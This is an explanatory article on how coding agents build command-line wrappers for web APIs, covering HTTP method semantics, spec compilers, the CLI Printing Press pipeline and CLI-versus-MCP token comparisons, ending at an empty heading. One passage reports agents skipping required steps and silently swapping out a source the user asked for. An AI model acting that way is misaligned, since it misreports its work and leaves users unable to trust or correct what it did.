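# Command-line tools that coding agents generate from web APIs: how they are built, how they are checked, and the risks when agents call them

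## What does it mean to give an agent a command-line tool for a web service?

Most web services take instructions both from people, who click through a website, and from other programs, which send requests straight to the service's servers. The set of requests that a service accepts from other programs is its web API (application programming interface). An accounting service's API might let a program list invoices, record a payment or delete a customer, and each of these is one operation. Many providers describe their API in an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable file that lists the operations, their parameters, the addresses for requests and how to log in.

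A command-line interface, or CLI, is a program that a person runs by typing its name, a subcommand and some options. Some CLIs do all their work on the user's own machine. Others, called wrappers, do little there beyond turning the typed command into the matching web API request, sending it, and printing the answer. GitHub's `gh` is a well-known example. Programmers used to write wrappers by hand, mostly for other programmers. A coding agent can now write one, and the wrapper's main user may be another agent.

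An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. The model only produces text, so a separate program has to act on it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) calls this program agent scaffolding, while other writers call it a harness. It passes the user's request to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses, and returns the results so that the model can continue. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are widely used harnesses.

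### The life of one call

Suppose that the owner of a small firm asks an agent which invoices are overdue. The firm keeps its accounts with an online service, and the agent's machine has a wrapper for that service, an invented program with the name `ledger`. A line in the model's instructions mentions it. The model may first ask for the wrapper's help text by writing `ledger --help`. Then it writes:

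```
ledger invoices list --status overdue
```

So far this is only a string of text. The harness picks it out of the model's output, perhaps asks the owner for approval, and runs it in a shell, the program that starts other programs from typed commands. `ledger` matches the words "invoices list" to one operation of the API and builds a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers also use:

```
GET /v1/invoices?status=overdue HTTP/1.1
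Host: api.ledger.example
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c...
```

The first word is the method, which specifies the kind of action. The path after it identifies the thing to act on, and the part after the question mark contains the parameters. The last line contains the credential, a secret the server uses to determine on whose behalf the request is made. A wrapper usually reads the credential from a configuration file or an environment variable, so the model never has to write it.

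Each credential has a token scope, which is the set of operations and resources it permits. With a read-only token, `ledger` can list invoices, but the server will reject any attempt to delete one. Every command the wrapper offers will work with an administrator's token, including commands the user didn't have in mind when asking about overdue invoices.

The server checks the credential, looks up the records and sends back a response:

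```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"invoices": [{"id": "inv_1042", "customer": "Harbour Dental",
  "due": "2026-09-12", "amount": 1840}], "next_page": "p2"}
```

The number 200 is a status code, and the rest is JSON, a common text format for names and values. `ledger` prints the JSON or a tidier table made from it, then exits with its own code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. The harness collects the printed text and adds it to the model's next input. The model then either answers the owner or writes another command.

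In this exchange, the model's only information about the account is the text that the wrapper prints. The response above contains a `next_page` field, which means that there are more overdue invoices on a second page. If `ledger` omits that field from its table, the model will receive one invoice and no error, and will probably tell the owner that only Harbour Dental is late. A wrong or incomplete answer that looks like a success is a silent failure.

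### What a status code tells the client

*HTTP response status codes*, a page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, groups the codes into five classes by their first digit: informational (1), successful (2), redirection (3), client error (4) and server error (5). *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the HTTP standard published as RFC 9110, defines most of the individual codes. Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references* reproduces the standard with line numbers.

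Among HTTP's success codes, 200 means that the request succeeded, 201 that it created something new, and 204 that it succeeded and the server has nothing further to send. A 202 means only that the server has accepted the request for processing. The work is not finished and may never happen, and HTTP has no way to send an updated code later. If a wrapper prints "deleted" after receiving a 202, the item may still exist.

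An agent can also misread errors. A 403 means the server understood the request but refuses it. If the request included a credential, that credential was insufficient, and the client should not automatically retry with it. A 404 can mean that the resource does not exist or that the server is hiding it from this client, so an agent that takes a 404 as proof that a customer is missing may create a duplicate. A 429 usually means the client has exceeded the provider's rate limit, its cap on requests in a given time. A 503 indicates temporary overload or maintenance, and the server can attach a `Retry-After` header that suggests how long to wait. A 504 means an intermediate server timed out waiting for another server's response, but the operation may still have succeeded.

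A status code doesn't show whether the client requested the right thing. For example, a request for the wrong customer's invoices still returns 200.

### Four ways to reach the same API

A wrapper is only one way to connect an agent to a service. With raw HTTP requests, often sent with the general-purpose program `curl`, the model has to write the address, parameters and login header correctly each time. With a CLI, the model writes a short command and the wrapper fills in the rest. An MCP server is a program that offers operations as typed tools under the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for describing them; the model picks a tool and supplies its arguments. Alier Forment and colleagues give the example of opening a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into shared code. Through MCP the model selects a tool named `create_pull_request`, and through the CLI it writes `gh pr create`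 with a title and a body. They say that MCP puts a description of every operation into every request to the model, while with a CLI the model relies on what it learned in training. The model can do that for `gh`, but hardly for a wrapper that another agent has just written, where it has to rely on the help text. The model can also write a short program that calls ready-made functions from a library. Such a program can go through five hundred invoices and print only the total. Published estimates of what MCP costs compared with a CLI differ more than tenfold.

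Whichever way the agent takes, it usually ends up sending the service an HTTP request. The effect on the owner's data depends on that request and on the scope of the credential it carries. The HTTP method is an unreliable sign of whether a request is dangerous, even though it is the obvious thing to check.

### Safe methods and idempotent methods

Fielding and colleagues call an HTTP method safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. A safe request can still have side effects, because the term describes only what the client asked for. Most servers log every request, and a GET request sent when someone clicks an advertisement will often charge the advertiser.

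Some content-editing software puts actions into ordinary web addresses, such as `page?do=delete`. The standard requires the address's owner to block the action when a request uses a safe method, because crawlers and browsers fetch links automatically on the assumption that fetching does no harm. Not every owner will have complied, so an agent that builds a wrapper from captured traffic (a recording of the requests that a website's own pages make) could turn a deletion into a command that looks like a read.

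Client software can also use the distinction to warn users. Fielding and colleagues recommend that it distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones when it presents possible actions, so that the user learns of an unsafe action before the request is sent. A CLI makes this harder because it hides the HTTP method. When the model writes `ledger customers remove c_88`, the harness receives only the command. Unless the harness has been configured with which subcommands write data, whether this one does can only be inferred from the command's wording.

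A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. All safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT, which replaces a resource, and DELETE. Idempotence allows retries. If a client sends a PUT and the connection breaks before a response arrives, the client has no confirmation that the change went through. It can send the PUT again because the intended result is the same either way.

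POST, which asks the server to process content in whatever way the resource defines, gives no such assurance. If `ledger reminders send` makes a POST request and the connection breaks, a second attempt may send the customer a second reminder. Fielding and colleagues advise clients not to repeat such a request automatically unless they know that the operation is in fact idempotent or can establish that the original request never took effect. Some services solve the problem with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, PATCH, which changes part of a resource, is also not guaranteed to be idempotent, though a service may make it so.

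| Method | Usual purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a resource | yes | yes |
| PUT | Replace a resource | no | yes |
| DELETE | Remove a resource | no | yes |
| PATCH | Change part of a resource | no | not guaranteed |
| POST | Whatever processing the resource defines | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

An agent or a programmer can easily misread the DELETE row by taking "idempotent" to mean "harmless". If `ledger customers remove c_88` sends a DELETE, the first request removes the customer and may destroy ten years of billing history. A second request finds nothing to remove and perhaps returns a 404. The operation is idempotent because the second request leaves the account in the same state as the first did. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* lists PUT and DELETE together as idempotent but unsafe. A wrapper that retries every DELETE after a timeout is following the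 standard correctly, but the first request to get through still causes the loss.

Fielding and colleagues liken the DELETE method to the Unix command `rm` and let each implementation decide whether to erase the underlying data. One service may treat it as a soft delete, which a customer can reverse for a set period, while another erases the data immediately, and both can return the same 204 status code. PUT can also destroy data because it replaces the whole resource, so a wrapper that sends only the fields the agent mentioned may blank all the others.

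HTTP does not enforce any of these properties either. They are conventions, and each provider decides whether to follow them. If a provider offered a DELETE on an address like `/backups/latest`, each repeated request would delete another backup, so a tool that retried DELETE requests on the assumption that repeating them is safe could delete several.

### When reads and deletions both travel as POST

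With GraphQL, a widely used language for API requests, the method reveals even less. The client writes a short document that spells out the data it wants or the change it wants. A read is a query and a write is a mutation. Here is one of each, with the headers left out:

```
POST /graphql
{"query": "query { customer(id: \"c_88\") { name } }"}

POST /graphql
{"query": "mutation { deleteCustomer(id: \"c_88\") { id } }"}
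```

In GraphQL, reads and writes can use the same method and address. Under the GraphQL project's draft specification for HTTP, a server must accept POST, may also accept GET, and may not require different addresses for queries (reads) and mutations (writes). A GET request may never run a mutation, so a GraphQL request that arrives by GET should be a read, but one that arrives by POST could be a read or a write. GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* gives developers the same rule, and Apollo's *Operation request format* documents it for Apollo Server, a common implementation, which accepts queries and mutations by POST and also accepts queries by GET.

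A program therefore has to parse the body to tell a read from a write. The JSON field is named `query` even when it contains a mutation, and a document can hold several operations, with a separate field, `operationName`, selecting the one that runs. Parsing is reliable on services that follow the specification, because only the top-level fields of a mutation may have side effects, according to GraphQL's guide to mutations. But it only separates reads from writes. A mutation that corrects the spelling of a customer's name and one that deletes the customer differ in the name of a field, which the API's designer chose.

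GraphQL also makes the status code a less reliable sign of success. When a server replies in the older `application/json` format, the draft GraphQL-over-HTTP specification recommends a 200 for every well-formed request, even if the operation failed. A document with a syntax error or a request that leaves out a required value should get a 200, with the error described in the body. This is because an error code in that format might come from an intermediate machine, so the client could not trust it. The draft also defines a newer response format in which a server must not use a success code if it could not produce a proper GraphQL response. A wrapper that checks only the status code can still report success for an operation that never ran.

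Other APIs also use POST for reads, often because the search terms are too long for a web address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, point out that nobody can recognise such a request as a harmless read without specific knowledge of the server. They propose a new method, QUERY, which carries its input in the body as POST does but is by definition safe and idempotent. It became a proposed internet standard in June 2026. Until providers adopt it, a harness that blocks every POST will block many ordinary reads, and one that allows every POST will also allow deletions sent by POST.

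Anyone who gives an agent a generated wrapper therefore needs to know whether the wrapper works as its help text describes, and what can happen to the live account when an agent runs it. For example, `ledger invoices list --status overdue` should send the right request and print the full response. But a wrapper can reproduce an API without error and still give an agent a working command for erasing a production database. With a read-only token, even a badly broken wrapper may regularly mislead its user without changing any records.

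## How does a coding agent turn a web API into a command-line tool?

There are two ways to build a wrapper like `ledger`. A fixed program can compile the service's OpenAPI specification into commands, without a language model except perhaps to start the program. Alternatively, a coding agent can research the service, decide which commands would be useful and write the tool. The two approaches can overlap. CLI Printing Press, for example, takes the second but runs its own compiler partway through.

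### Compiling a specification

Postman, which makes software for testing and documenting APIs, and Stainless, which generates client libraries, both offer specification compilers, as do Speakeasy, Fern and DuckTap. The compiler goes through the specification one operation at a time and writes a command for each. In *Introducing the CLI Generator*, Litovsky explains that Postman's compiler groups the commands by the hierarchy of the API's addresses or by tags, the labels that a specification's author attaches to operations. In *Stainless CLI generator*, Kim explains that commands in Stainless's tools give the resource first, then the method, then the arguments, as in `your-project people retrieve --id 123`.

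Both generators produce programs in the Go language, and each program compiles to a single file that runs without other software. Following Postman's *Generate CLI from your collection or specification*, the user downloads the source code and builds it with two commands.

Flags are awkward for nested data in a request, such as a customer with an address that has a city, because tab completion and help text need a fixed list of flags and nesting can go arbitrarily deep. Kim explains that Stainless compromises by using dots for up to two levels, as in `--address.city`, and accepting JSON or YAML (another text format for structured data) for anything deeper. The user can also supply a whole request body and override parts of it with flags.

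An agent learns the commands from the help text or from skill files, which are written instructions that a harness loads into the model's input when a task needs them. Postman's generator writes a skill file for each group of commands and one for each command, so that the model can load only what it needs. The samples in Litovsky's post are slightly inconsistent. The invented music CLI lists a command `albums get`, but the matching skill file describes `albums get-an-album`. The samples may come from different builds, but an agent that followed the skill file would still type a command missing from the CLI's list.

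Google's Workspace CLI, which covers Gmail, Drive and the company's other office services, builds its commands at run time from the API descriptions that Google publishes. When Google adds an operation to those descriptions, a command for it can appear without anyone generating or installing a new tool.

### One operation, worked through

The invented accounting service might publish a specification with this fragment:

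```yaml
servers:
  - url: https://api.ledger.example/v1
security:
  - token: []
paths:
  /invoices:
    get:
      operationId: listInvoices
      summary: List invoices
      tags: [invoices]
      parameters:
        - {name: status, in: query,
           schema: {type: string, enum: [draft, open, overdue, paid]}}
        - {name: limit, in: query,
           schema: {type: integer, minimum: 1, maximum: 100, default: 20}}
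        - {name: page, in: query, schema: {type: string}}
      responses:
        "200": {description: One page of invoices}
components:
  securitySchemes:
    token: {type: http, scheme: bearer}
```

The fragment describes one operation, a GET request to `/invoices` with three optional parameters. The last line specifies a bearer token as the credential. From this a compiler could write the following help text, in the style of Postman's samples:

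```
$ ledger invoices list --help
List invoices

Flags:
  --limit int       Default: 20. Minimum: 1. Maximum: 100.
  --page string
  --status string   One of: draft, open, overdue, paid.
```

The user stores the token in an environment variable once, and the agent runs the command. In the transcript below, `echo $?` prints the exit code of the previous command.

```
$ export LEDGER_TOKEN=7f3c...
$ ledger invoices list --status overdue --json
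{"invoices": [{"id": "inv_1042", "customer": "Harbour Dental",
  "due": "2026-09-12", "amount": 1840}], "next_page": "p2"}
$ echo $?
0
```

Much of this comes straight from the specification, but some of it doesn't.

| Part of the tool | In the specification | Left to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Address, path and method | Timeout, retries |
| Command name | Tag `invoices`, identifier `listInvoices` | Shortening the identifier to `list` |
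| Flags | Names, types, allowed values, limits | What `--page` expects |
| Login | Bearer token | The variable name `LEDGER_TOKEN` |
| Output | A 200 means success | Which fields to print, whether to fetch page `p2` |
| Exit code | Nothing | All of it |

The guess about `--page` matters most. Nothing in the fragment connects the `page` parameter with the `next_page` field in the response. A generator that recognises the pattern can fetch all the pages, as Stainless's CLIs do for lists. A generator that misses it will return only the first page with exit code 0, which indicates success even when there are more pages.

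The amount is also unclear, since 1840 might mean 1,840 dollars or, if the service counts in cents, 18 dollars and 40 cents. The specification's author could have settled this by describing the response, but many would not think to. Kim writes for companies that generate a CLI for their own API, whose developers know the answer or can ask a colleague. Someone who wraps another company's API has to check the documentation or infer the answer from live data.

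### The agent-driven pipeline

OpenAI's cli-creator, a skill for its Codex harness, has the agent build a CLI from API documentation, a specification or existing scripts. CLI-Anything starts from an application's source code, which suits programs without a web API. CLI Printing Press, by the developer Matt Van Horn, accepts a specification, a recording of web traffic or just the name of a service. It consists of a Go program and a skill that takes the agent through a series of phases. The durations below are Van Horn's own figures, from the project's introductory document for version 2.4.0 of 27 April, in pkg.go.dev's *CLI Printing Press* (2026).

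| Phase | Stated minutes | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–3 | Find a specification and any earlier research |
| 1 | 5–10 | Research the service and its users |
| 1.5 | 5–10 | Catalogue the features of rival tools |
| 1.7 | 2–5 | Capture traffic, if needed |
| 2 | 1–2 | Generate the CLI and an MCP server |
| 3 | 10–20 | Build the added features |
| 4 | 3–8 | Run the checks |
| 5 | 2–5 | Try read-only commands on the live service (optional) |

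The total comes to between 29 and 63 minutes, and the compiler accounts for only one or two of them.

In phase 0 the agent works out what the user has supplied. BrowserAct's *printing-press*, a copy of the skill for version 4, contains the detailed instructions. If the user gives a web address, the agent fetches it and looks at the first lines. A file that begins with `openapi:` is a specification. JSON with the keys `log` and `entries` is a HAR file, a recording of web traffic exported from a browser. If the address returns an ordinary web page, the agent asks whether the user wants the official API or the website itself.

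The agent also looks for a login key on the user's machine and asks permission to use it for the live test. It says it will use the key only for listing, fetching and health checks, but this limit is an instruction to the model and doesn't change the key's permissions.

The research phase produces a brief covering what people use the API for, the three to five tasks that matter most to heavy users, what competing tools offer, and which data deserves a local copy. The agent also searches the leading wrapper's bug reports for words such as "403", "blocked" and "deprecated", because the project may be pointless if the service blocks automated requests.

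To build the catalogue, the agent lists every feature it can find in rival CLIs, MCP servers, plugins and scripts, and adds its own ideas. The user can change the list before the agent writes any code. In version 4, the approved list is binding. If the agent can't build a feature, it must return to the list and ask the user again instead of quietly leaving a stub (a placeholder that does no real work).

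The Go program turns the specification into a CLI and an MCP server, and both use the same code to send requests. Generation is quick because no model writes this part of the code. The program accepts only a specification, so if there isn't one, the agent must first make one from captured traffic.

The longest phase adds commands that don't correspond to any single API operation. The Printing Press first classifies the API by the names of its resources and fields. Invoices and amounts suggest a payments API, and the built-in templates for such APIs include `reconcile` and `revenue` commands. For `ledger`, the `revenue` command would need rules for whether to count draft invoices and how to handle invoices in two currencies. The fragment above specifies neither, and a wrong choice would produce a plausible total without an error.

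Users can have Codex write the code for this phase while Claude does the research and review. Van Horn claims that this uses about 60% fewer tokens of Claude Opus, the more expensive model. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and model providers charge by the token.)

### Inferring an API from captured traffic

Many websites have no published API, but their pages still fetch data from the company's servers. When a browser loads a page of invoices, the page's code sends requests much like those an official client would send. A recording of those requests can therefore serve as at least a partial specification.

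Suppose that a user opens two invoices in the browser and the recording contains these lines:

```
GET /api/invoices/inv_1042?view=full
GET /api/invoices/inv_1043?view=full
```

The program that reads the recording would discard images, fonts and requests to advertisers, then compare the remaining requests. The part of the path that differs between the two lines looks like an identifier, so they become one operation, `GET /api/invoices/{id}`. The responses show which fields exist and whether each holds text or a number. The headers show how the site recognises a logged-in user, often by a cookie, which is a piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request.

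A recording contains only what somebody did while it ran. In the example, `view` had the same value both times, so the program can't determine whether other values exist or whether the server needs the parameter at all. If every invoice in the recording had a due date, the field will look required. Recordings contain few errors, because a person clicking through a working website rarely causes them. It is even harder to infer what a request does, because the HTTP method doesn't reliably indicate it.

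BrowserAct's copy of the skill lists several obstacles that the agent should look for on some sites, including extra values that a page computes to prove that a request came from the site's own form. Another is the persisted GraphQL query, where the server stores the query's text and the page sends a short code in its place. A wrapper can send the same code without understanding the query, but the wrapper may stop working when the company next updates its site.

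The Printing Press uses a browser only to learn which requests a website makes. The finished CLI must work without a browser, either by repeating those requests or by extracting data from the page's text. If the data is available only by running code inside a live page, the skill instructs the agent to stop or change the plan. For APIs inferred this way, the generated tool starts at a low request rate, raises it while requests succeed and lowers it after an HTTP 429 ("too many requests") response. The user must consent before the browser is opened, but this doesn't mean that the provider has consented.

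### From version 2.4.0 to version 4

The project has developed quickly. pkg.go.dev's *cli printing press* (2026) dates version 1.3.2 to 11 April and lists version 4 as the highest major version. Ray Data Co's *Printing Press Install* (2026) records that a firm had installed version 4.0.3 by 7 May. Claude Marketplaces' directory entry, *Printing Press*, lists the last update as 21 August. The public library has grown from 24 finished CLIs in the April document to 156 on the Printing Press home page.

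Version 2 of the skill requires fewer research documents than earlier versions and merges several late rounds of checks, according to a note in Remote OpenClaw's */printing-press*, another copy of the skill. The older process often found obvious failures late.

Most of the later changes deal with agents that skip steps. In one run for a tool that combined several services, the agent gave itself several reasons not to capture traffic and replaced a source the user had asked for without telling the user. BrowserAct's copy now explicitly bans eight such reasons, including "The documentation looks thorough enough". The agent must also record a decision for each source in a file, and it can't start the feature catalogue until that file exists, so phase 1.7 runs before phase 1.5 despite the numbering.

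Tessl's *printing-press*, an undated copy that appears to be newer, goes further by dividing the instructions into a file for each phase, forbidding the agent to work from memory, and keeping a ledger of receipts that determines which phase comes next. It also modifies the generated MCP servers that offer one tool for reading data and another for changing it, so that the second tool only previews a change until the caller sets `confirm` to true.

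The rules on live tests have also changed since version 2.4.0, when the tests were optional. BrowserAct's copy of the version 4 skill is inconsistent. Its outline still calls live tests optional, and if the user withholds a key, the agent checks the CLI only against simulated responses. But one of its rules forbids shipping a CLI that hasn't been tested against real targets. In Tessl's copy, a run is finished only after the live tests. A run is still expected to take 30 to 60 minutes.

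### Output and flags meant for agents

CLIs from the Printing Press detect where their output is going, and print a table if it goes to a screen or JSON if it goes to another program. Most harnesses capture output through a pipe, a channel from one program to another, so the model gets JSON by default.

The `--compact` option keeps only the fields that the generator treats as most important, typically the identifier, name, status and timestamps. Van Horn claims that this reduces the number of tokens by 60 to 80%. If the generator kept exactly those fields for `ledger`, an agent could see which invoices are overdue but not their amounts. The `--select` option lets the agent choose the fields.

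Exit codes save the agent from interpreting an error message. The Printing Press uses six:

| Code | Meaning | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Success | Use the output |
| 2 | Wrong usage | Correct the command |
| 3 | Not found | Check the identifier |
| 4 | Login problem | Ask the user about the credential |
| 5 | API error | Read the message before trying again |
| 7 | Rate limited | Wait |

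According to Van Horn, agents can use these codes to correct themselves in one retry. But the codes can't be clearer than the server's response, so exit code 3 is as ambiguous as the 404 that triggers it.

Pipes can also hide a failed command's exit code. Van Horn recommends passing the JSON to `jq`, a small program that filters it, as in `ledger invoices list --json | jq '.invoices'`. By default, common shells report only the exit code of the last program in a pipe. If the server refuses the request and `ledger` exits with 7, `jq` may receive nothing, finish normally and return 0. The agent then gets an empty result and a code for success. Turning on a shell setting called `pipefail` prevents the false success code.

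With `--dry-run`, a command prints what it would do without doing it. For example, `ledger customers remove c_88 --dry-run` might print `DELETE /v1/customers/c_88`. This can reveal that the agent has picked the wrong customer, but not that the server would also delete the customer's invoices, because the wrapper sends no request to the server. Two other flags, `--yes` and `--no-input`, let a command run without stopping for an answer. An agent needs this because a program that waits for a keypress may wait forever, but `--yes` also removes the confirmation prompt a person would normally see before a deletion.

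### The local copy of the data

Most compiled wrappers send the API a request for every query. The Printing Press can also give a CLI a local copy of the service's data in SQLite, a database stored in an ordinary file. A `sync` command downloads the records and saves its position so that the next run can fetch only what is new. `search` then searches the text of the local copy, and `sql` runs queries on it in SQL, the standard database language.

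A local copy of the data makes some questions much easier to answer. An API for tracking tasks may offer a list of tasks and a list of their links, but no way to ask for every blocked task whose blocker has been stuck for a week. With a local copy, that takes one query. The Printing Press home page gives this example for Linear, a task tracker, with a stated response time of 50 milliseconds. However, an unmodified SQLite would reject the sample query because it uses `age`, `now` and `interval`, which belong to PostgreSQL, a different database.

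The local copy is only as current as the last sync. Version 2.4.0 can run a brief refresh before a read, and the user can force a live request with `--data-source live`. A sync that fetches only new or edited records can also miss changes. For example, an invoice becomes overdue when a date passes, but the service may not record that as an edit. The next sync would then skip the invoice, and the local copy would still list it as open. A customer deleted on the website could also remain in the copy unless the API reports deletions.

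SQLite files are also easy to read for anyone with access to the machine. Ray Data Co noted in its security review that the copy is unencrypted, and that the project's documentation doesn't explain where the generated CLIs store their credentials. The firm decided to use the Printing Press only for public data such as weather and sports results, not for its payment, email or accounting services, a policy that would rule out building `ledger` with a local copy.

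### Repeatable compilation or agent-written code

The main argument for compilation is that it makes the tools easier to maintain. Kim argues that a company can keep its client libraries and CLI consistent by generating both from one specification. The same specification and generator version should produce the same commands. A mistake in the generator will affect every tool it makes, but it can be fixed for all of them in one place. Kim also reports that Claude Code used a generated CLI for Spotify's API with only the help text, though this is a single demonstration by the seller, without quantitative results.

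Van Horn replies that one command per operation makes a poor tool. The chat service Discord has more than 300 endpoints (addresses that accept requests). Discrawl, developer Peter Steinberger's tool for Discord, has 11 commands, mostly for archiving and searching conversations, and Van Horn considers it the better product. He also preferred gogcli, Steinberger's tool for Google's services, to Google's own Workspace CLI, based on a search of 34 posts on X, five YouTube videos and ten other web pages.

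This evidence is thin. Popularity doesn't settle the question either, since by Van Horn's count Google's tool had over 10,000 stars on GitHub after a week, against some 6,500 for gogcli. Steinberger also knew what he wanted from the service when he built his tools, and an agent that fills in templates may or may not choose as well. The argument is still right that a compiler can't invent the query about stuck tasks from a list of endpoints.

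For a service with a good specification, compilation looks like the better starting point, and an agent can add the few commands the user still needs. Without a specification, someone has to research the API, which an agent can do in minutes. The Printing Press uses both a compiler and an agent, so it would help users to know which of them produced each command. A reviewer can compare `ledger invoices list` with the specification line by line, but has to read the code or check the total by hand for `ledger revenue`, which isn't in the specification.

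The two approaches also differ whenever the API changes. The owner of a compiled CLI runs the generator again and can compare the old and new commands. A new run of the Printing Press overwrites the generated code, and the agent then rebuilds its additions, using the earlier research if the user agrees. The rebuilt `revenue` command may keep its name but treat draft invoices differently.

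## Do agents work better through a command line than through MCP?

CLI Printing Press generates a command-line tool and an MCP server from the same specification, so its users have to decide which one to give an agent. Developers often argue about this choice, mostly over cost. In the controlled comparisons published in 2026, neither interface consistently did better. The harness affected cost more than the interface did, and the largest gap in success rates arose mostly because MCP servers lacked operations the tasks needed.

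### The arguments on each side

The main argument for the command line is that MCP's tool descriptions take up space in every request. A language model retains nothing between requests, so many harnesses send all of an MCP server's tool descriptions each time. A harness that gives the model a shell can send a description of the shell alone, however many programs the model runs through it.

Another argument for the command line is that models were trained on decades of manuals and tutorials about shell commands, but on far less text about tool descriptions. Peter Steinberger, the developer of Discrawl and gogcli, made this argument in an interview cited by Alier Forment and colleagues. Pipes also reduce how much data the model has to read. With `ledger invoices list --json | jq '.invoices | length'`, the invoices go directly to `jq` and the model receives only their count, whereas an ordinary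 MCP call returns all the invoices to the model.

MCP's advantages come from its structure. A tool's description gives the type of each argument, so software can reject a malformed call before it reaches the service. An MCP server can also keep the credential away from the model and offer only some operations. MCP also works in applications that give the model no shell. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 14 dimensions. It favours MCP on nine and the CLI on three (setup, familiarity and speed on simple tasks), and rates them equal on two.

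That score depends heavily on their assumption that the CLI agent has an unrestricted shell while the MCP server is properly configured. In one example, the CLI agent queries a production database with an administrator's login, while the MCP tool enforces read-only access. A read-only login would have protected the database from the CLI agent too. They also say that a CLI has no way to discover commands at run time, but an agent can find them by reading the help text. A wrapper can also check arguments, so `ledger` could reject `--limit many` without contacting the server. Their conclusions come from analysis and cost modelling, not from running agents.

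### Where the token ratios come from

The most widely repeated figure is that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens as a CLI. Alier Forment and colleagues trace it to a benchmark by MindStudio, which attributes the figure to large tool catalogues and many calls. They trace lower estimates, down to about 3 times, to posts by Reinhard and Vensas. None of these estimates was peer reviewed, each used a different harness and task, and none was documented in enough detail for anyone to repeat the measurement.

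*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar range, with MCP using 2 to 30 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Because the comparison was with chat, it doesn't show whether a CLI would have used fewer tokens than MCP.

The ratio of MCP to CLI token use depends on the length of the server's tool descriptions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests to finish a task through a CLI and uses 100,000 input tokens in total. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) puts the tool descriptions of GitHub's full MCP server at about 55,000 tokens and those of a typical Slack server at about 2,000. Sending GitHub's descriptions 20 times adds 1.1 million tokens, so the MCP run uses 12 times as many tokens as the CLI run. Sending Slack's adds 40,000, for a ratio of 1.4. The number of tools in GitHub's catalogue also varies.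 The same paper lists 93, Malik and colleagues say 80, and Alier Forment and colleagues found 44 in the server they used.

The protocol doesn't require a harness to send the whole catalogue either. The harness can offer the model one tool that looks up descriptions and another that runs whichever tool the model picks. Malik and colleagues estimate that this cuts the initial token count for GitHub's catalogue from 55,000 to about 170. A CLI saves tokens in much the same way, since the model reads the help text of only the commands it needs. But any help text that `ledger` prints becomes part of the conversation, and the harness normally resends it with every later request.

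### One GitHub task in seven harnesses

Alier Forment and colleagues tried to compare the command line with MCP under controlled conditions. Every agent got the same job on a private GitHub repository: find a particular issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a directory contained. The experiment covered seven harnesses and five models, though not every combination. After each run, a program checked through GitHub's API that the branch, patch and pull request existed and that the reported file count was right, so agents got no credit for merely claiming success.

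Five of the harnesses support MCP and did the task both with GitHub's MCP server and with `gh`. The other two, pi and Tau, are small harnesses without MCP support. The table gives the median number of input tokens in completed runs.

| Harness | CLI | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 |
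| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 |

These medians mix different models, and some are based on only two runs. A fairer comparison is between the 13 cases in which the same harness and model completed the task through both MCP and the CLI. In those cases, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the CLI, with a median of 0.93. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated identical configurations, the largest run was typically 1.5 times the size of the smallest, and in one case 5.4 times. Nine of the 13 ratios lie between 0.61 and 1.30, so those differences may be due to chance.

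Much of the spread comes from how many calls the agents made. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, opencode made 17 tool calls through the CLI and nine through MCP. The MCP catalogue made each request larger, but there were fewer requests, so the totals were close, at 137,800 and 129,114 tokens. The ratio of 29 comes from Codex with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made 16 calls through the CLI and 108 through MCP. That ratio reflects the agent repeating itself more than the size of the catalogue.

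The harness made a much bigger difference. With no MCP servers attached, Claude Code's median was 28 times pi's, and Codex's was 5.6 times pi's. Claude Code sends descriptions of its 27 built-in tools with every request, so its input starts at about 22,000 tokens before the task adds anything. With the model GLM-5.2, it made 13 tool calls and used 278,455 tokens, roughly the number needed to send that opening text 13 times. The gap should not be attributed entirely to MCP support, because pi and Tau differ from the other harnesses in many ways.

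One harness, Hermes, looked up MCP tool descriptions on demand, and its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of the harnesses that sent all 44 descriptions. This fits the argument for on-demand loading, but Hermes also had one of the lower token counts when it used only the CLI.

Agents failed three of 19 runs with each interface, but the failed MCP runs cost more. At list prices, failed runs made up 12.9% of MCP spending ($0.41), compared with 2.2% of CLI spending ($0.06). Six failed runs are too few to show whether the interface caused this difference. A single run can also change the percentage substantially. The MCP figure was above 40% until Alier Forment and colleagues fixed a misconfigured credential in one expensive run and repeated it. In a later set of repetitions, agents completed 25 of 29 runs with each interface.

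The CLI and MCP runs had the same number of failures overall, but the results may differ between models. Without the smallest model, the CLI runs failed once in 14 attempts and the MCP runs three times. One combination, qwen-code driving GLM-5.2 through MCP, failed all four times that Alier Forment and colleagues tried it. However, they decided to separate out the smallest model only after seeing which runs had failed.

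An agent doesn't need MCP, at least for this kind of work. Using `gh`, `git` and a shell, both pi and Tau completed all four of their runs in the main experiment, and Tau failed only once in the repetitions. But GitHub has an unusually good CLI, and a service without one would be a harder test.

### When agents use a different interface

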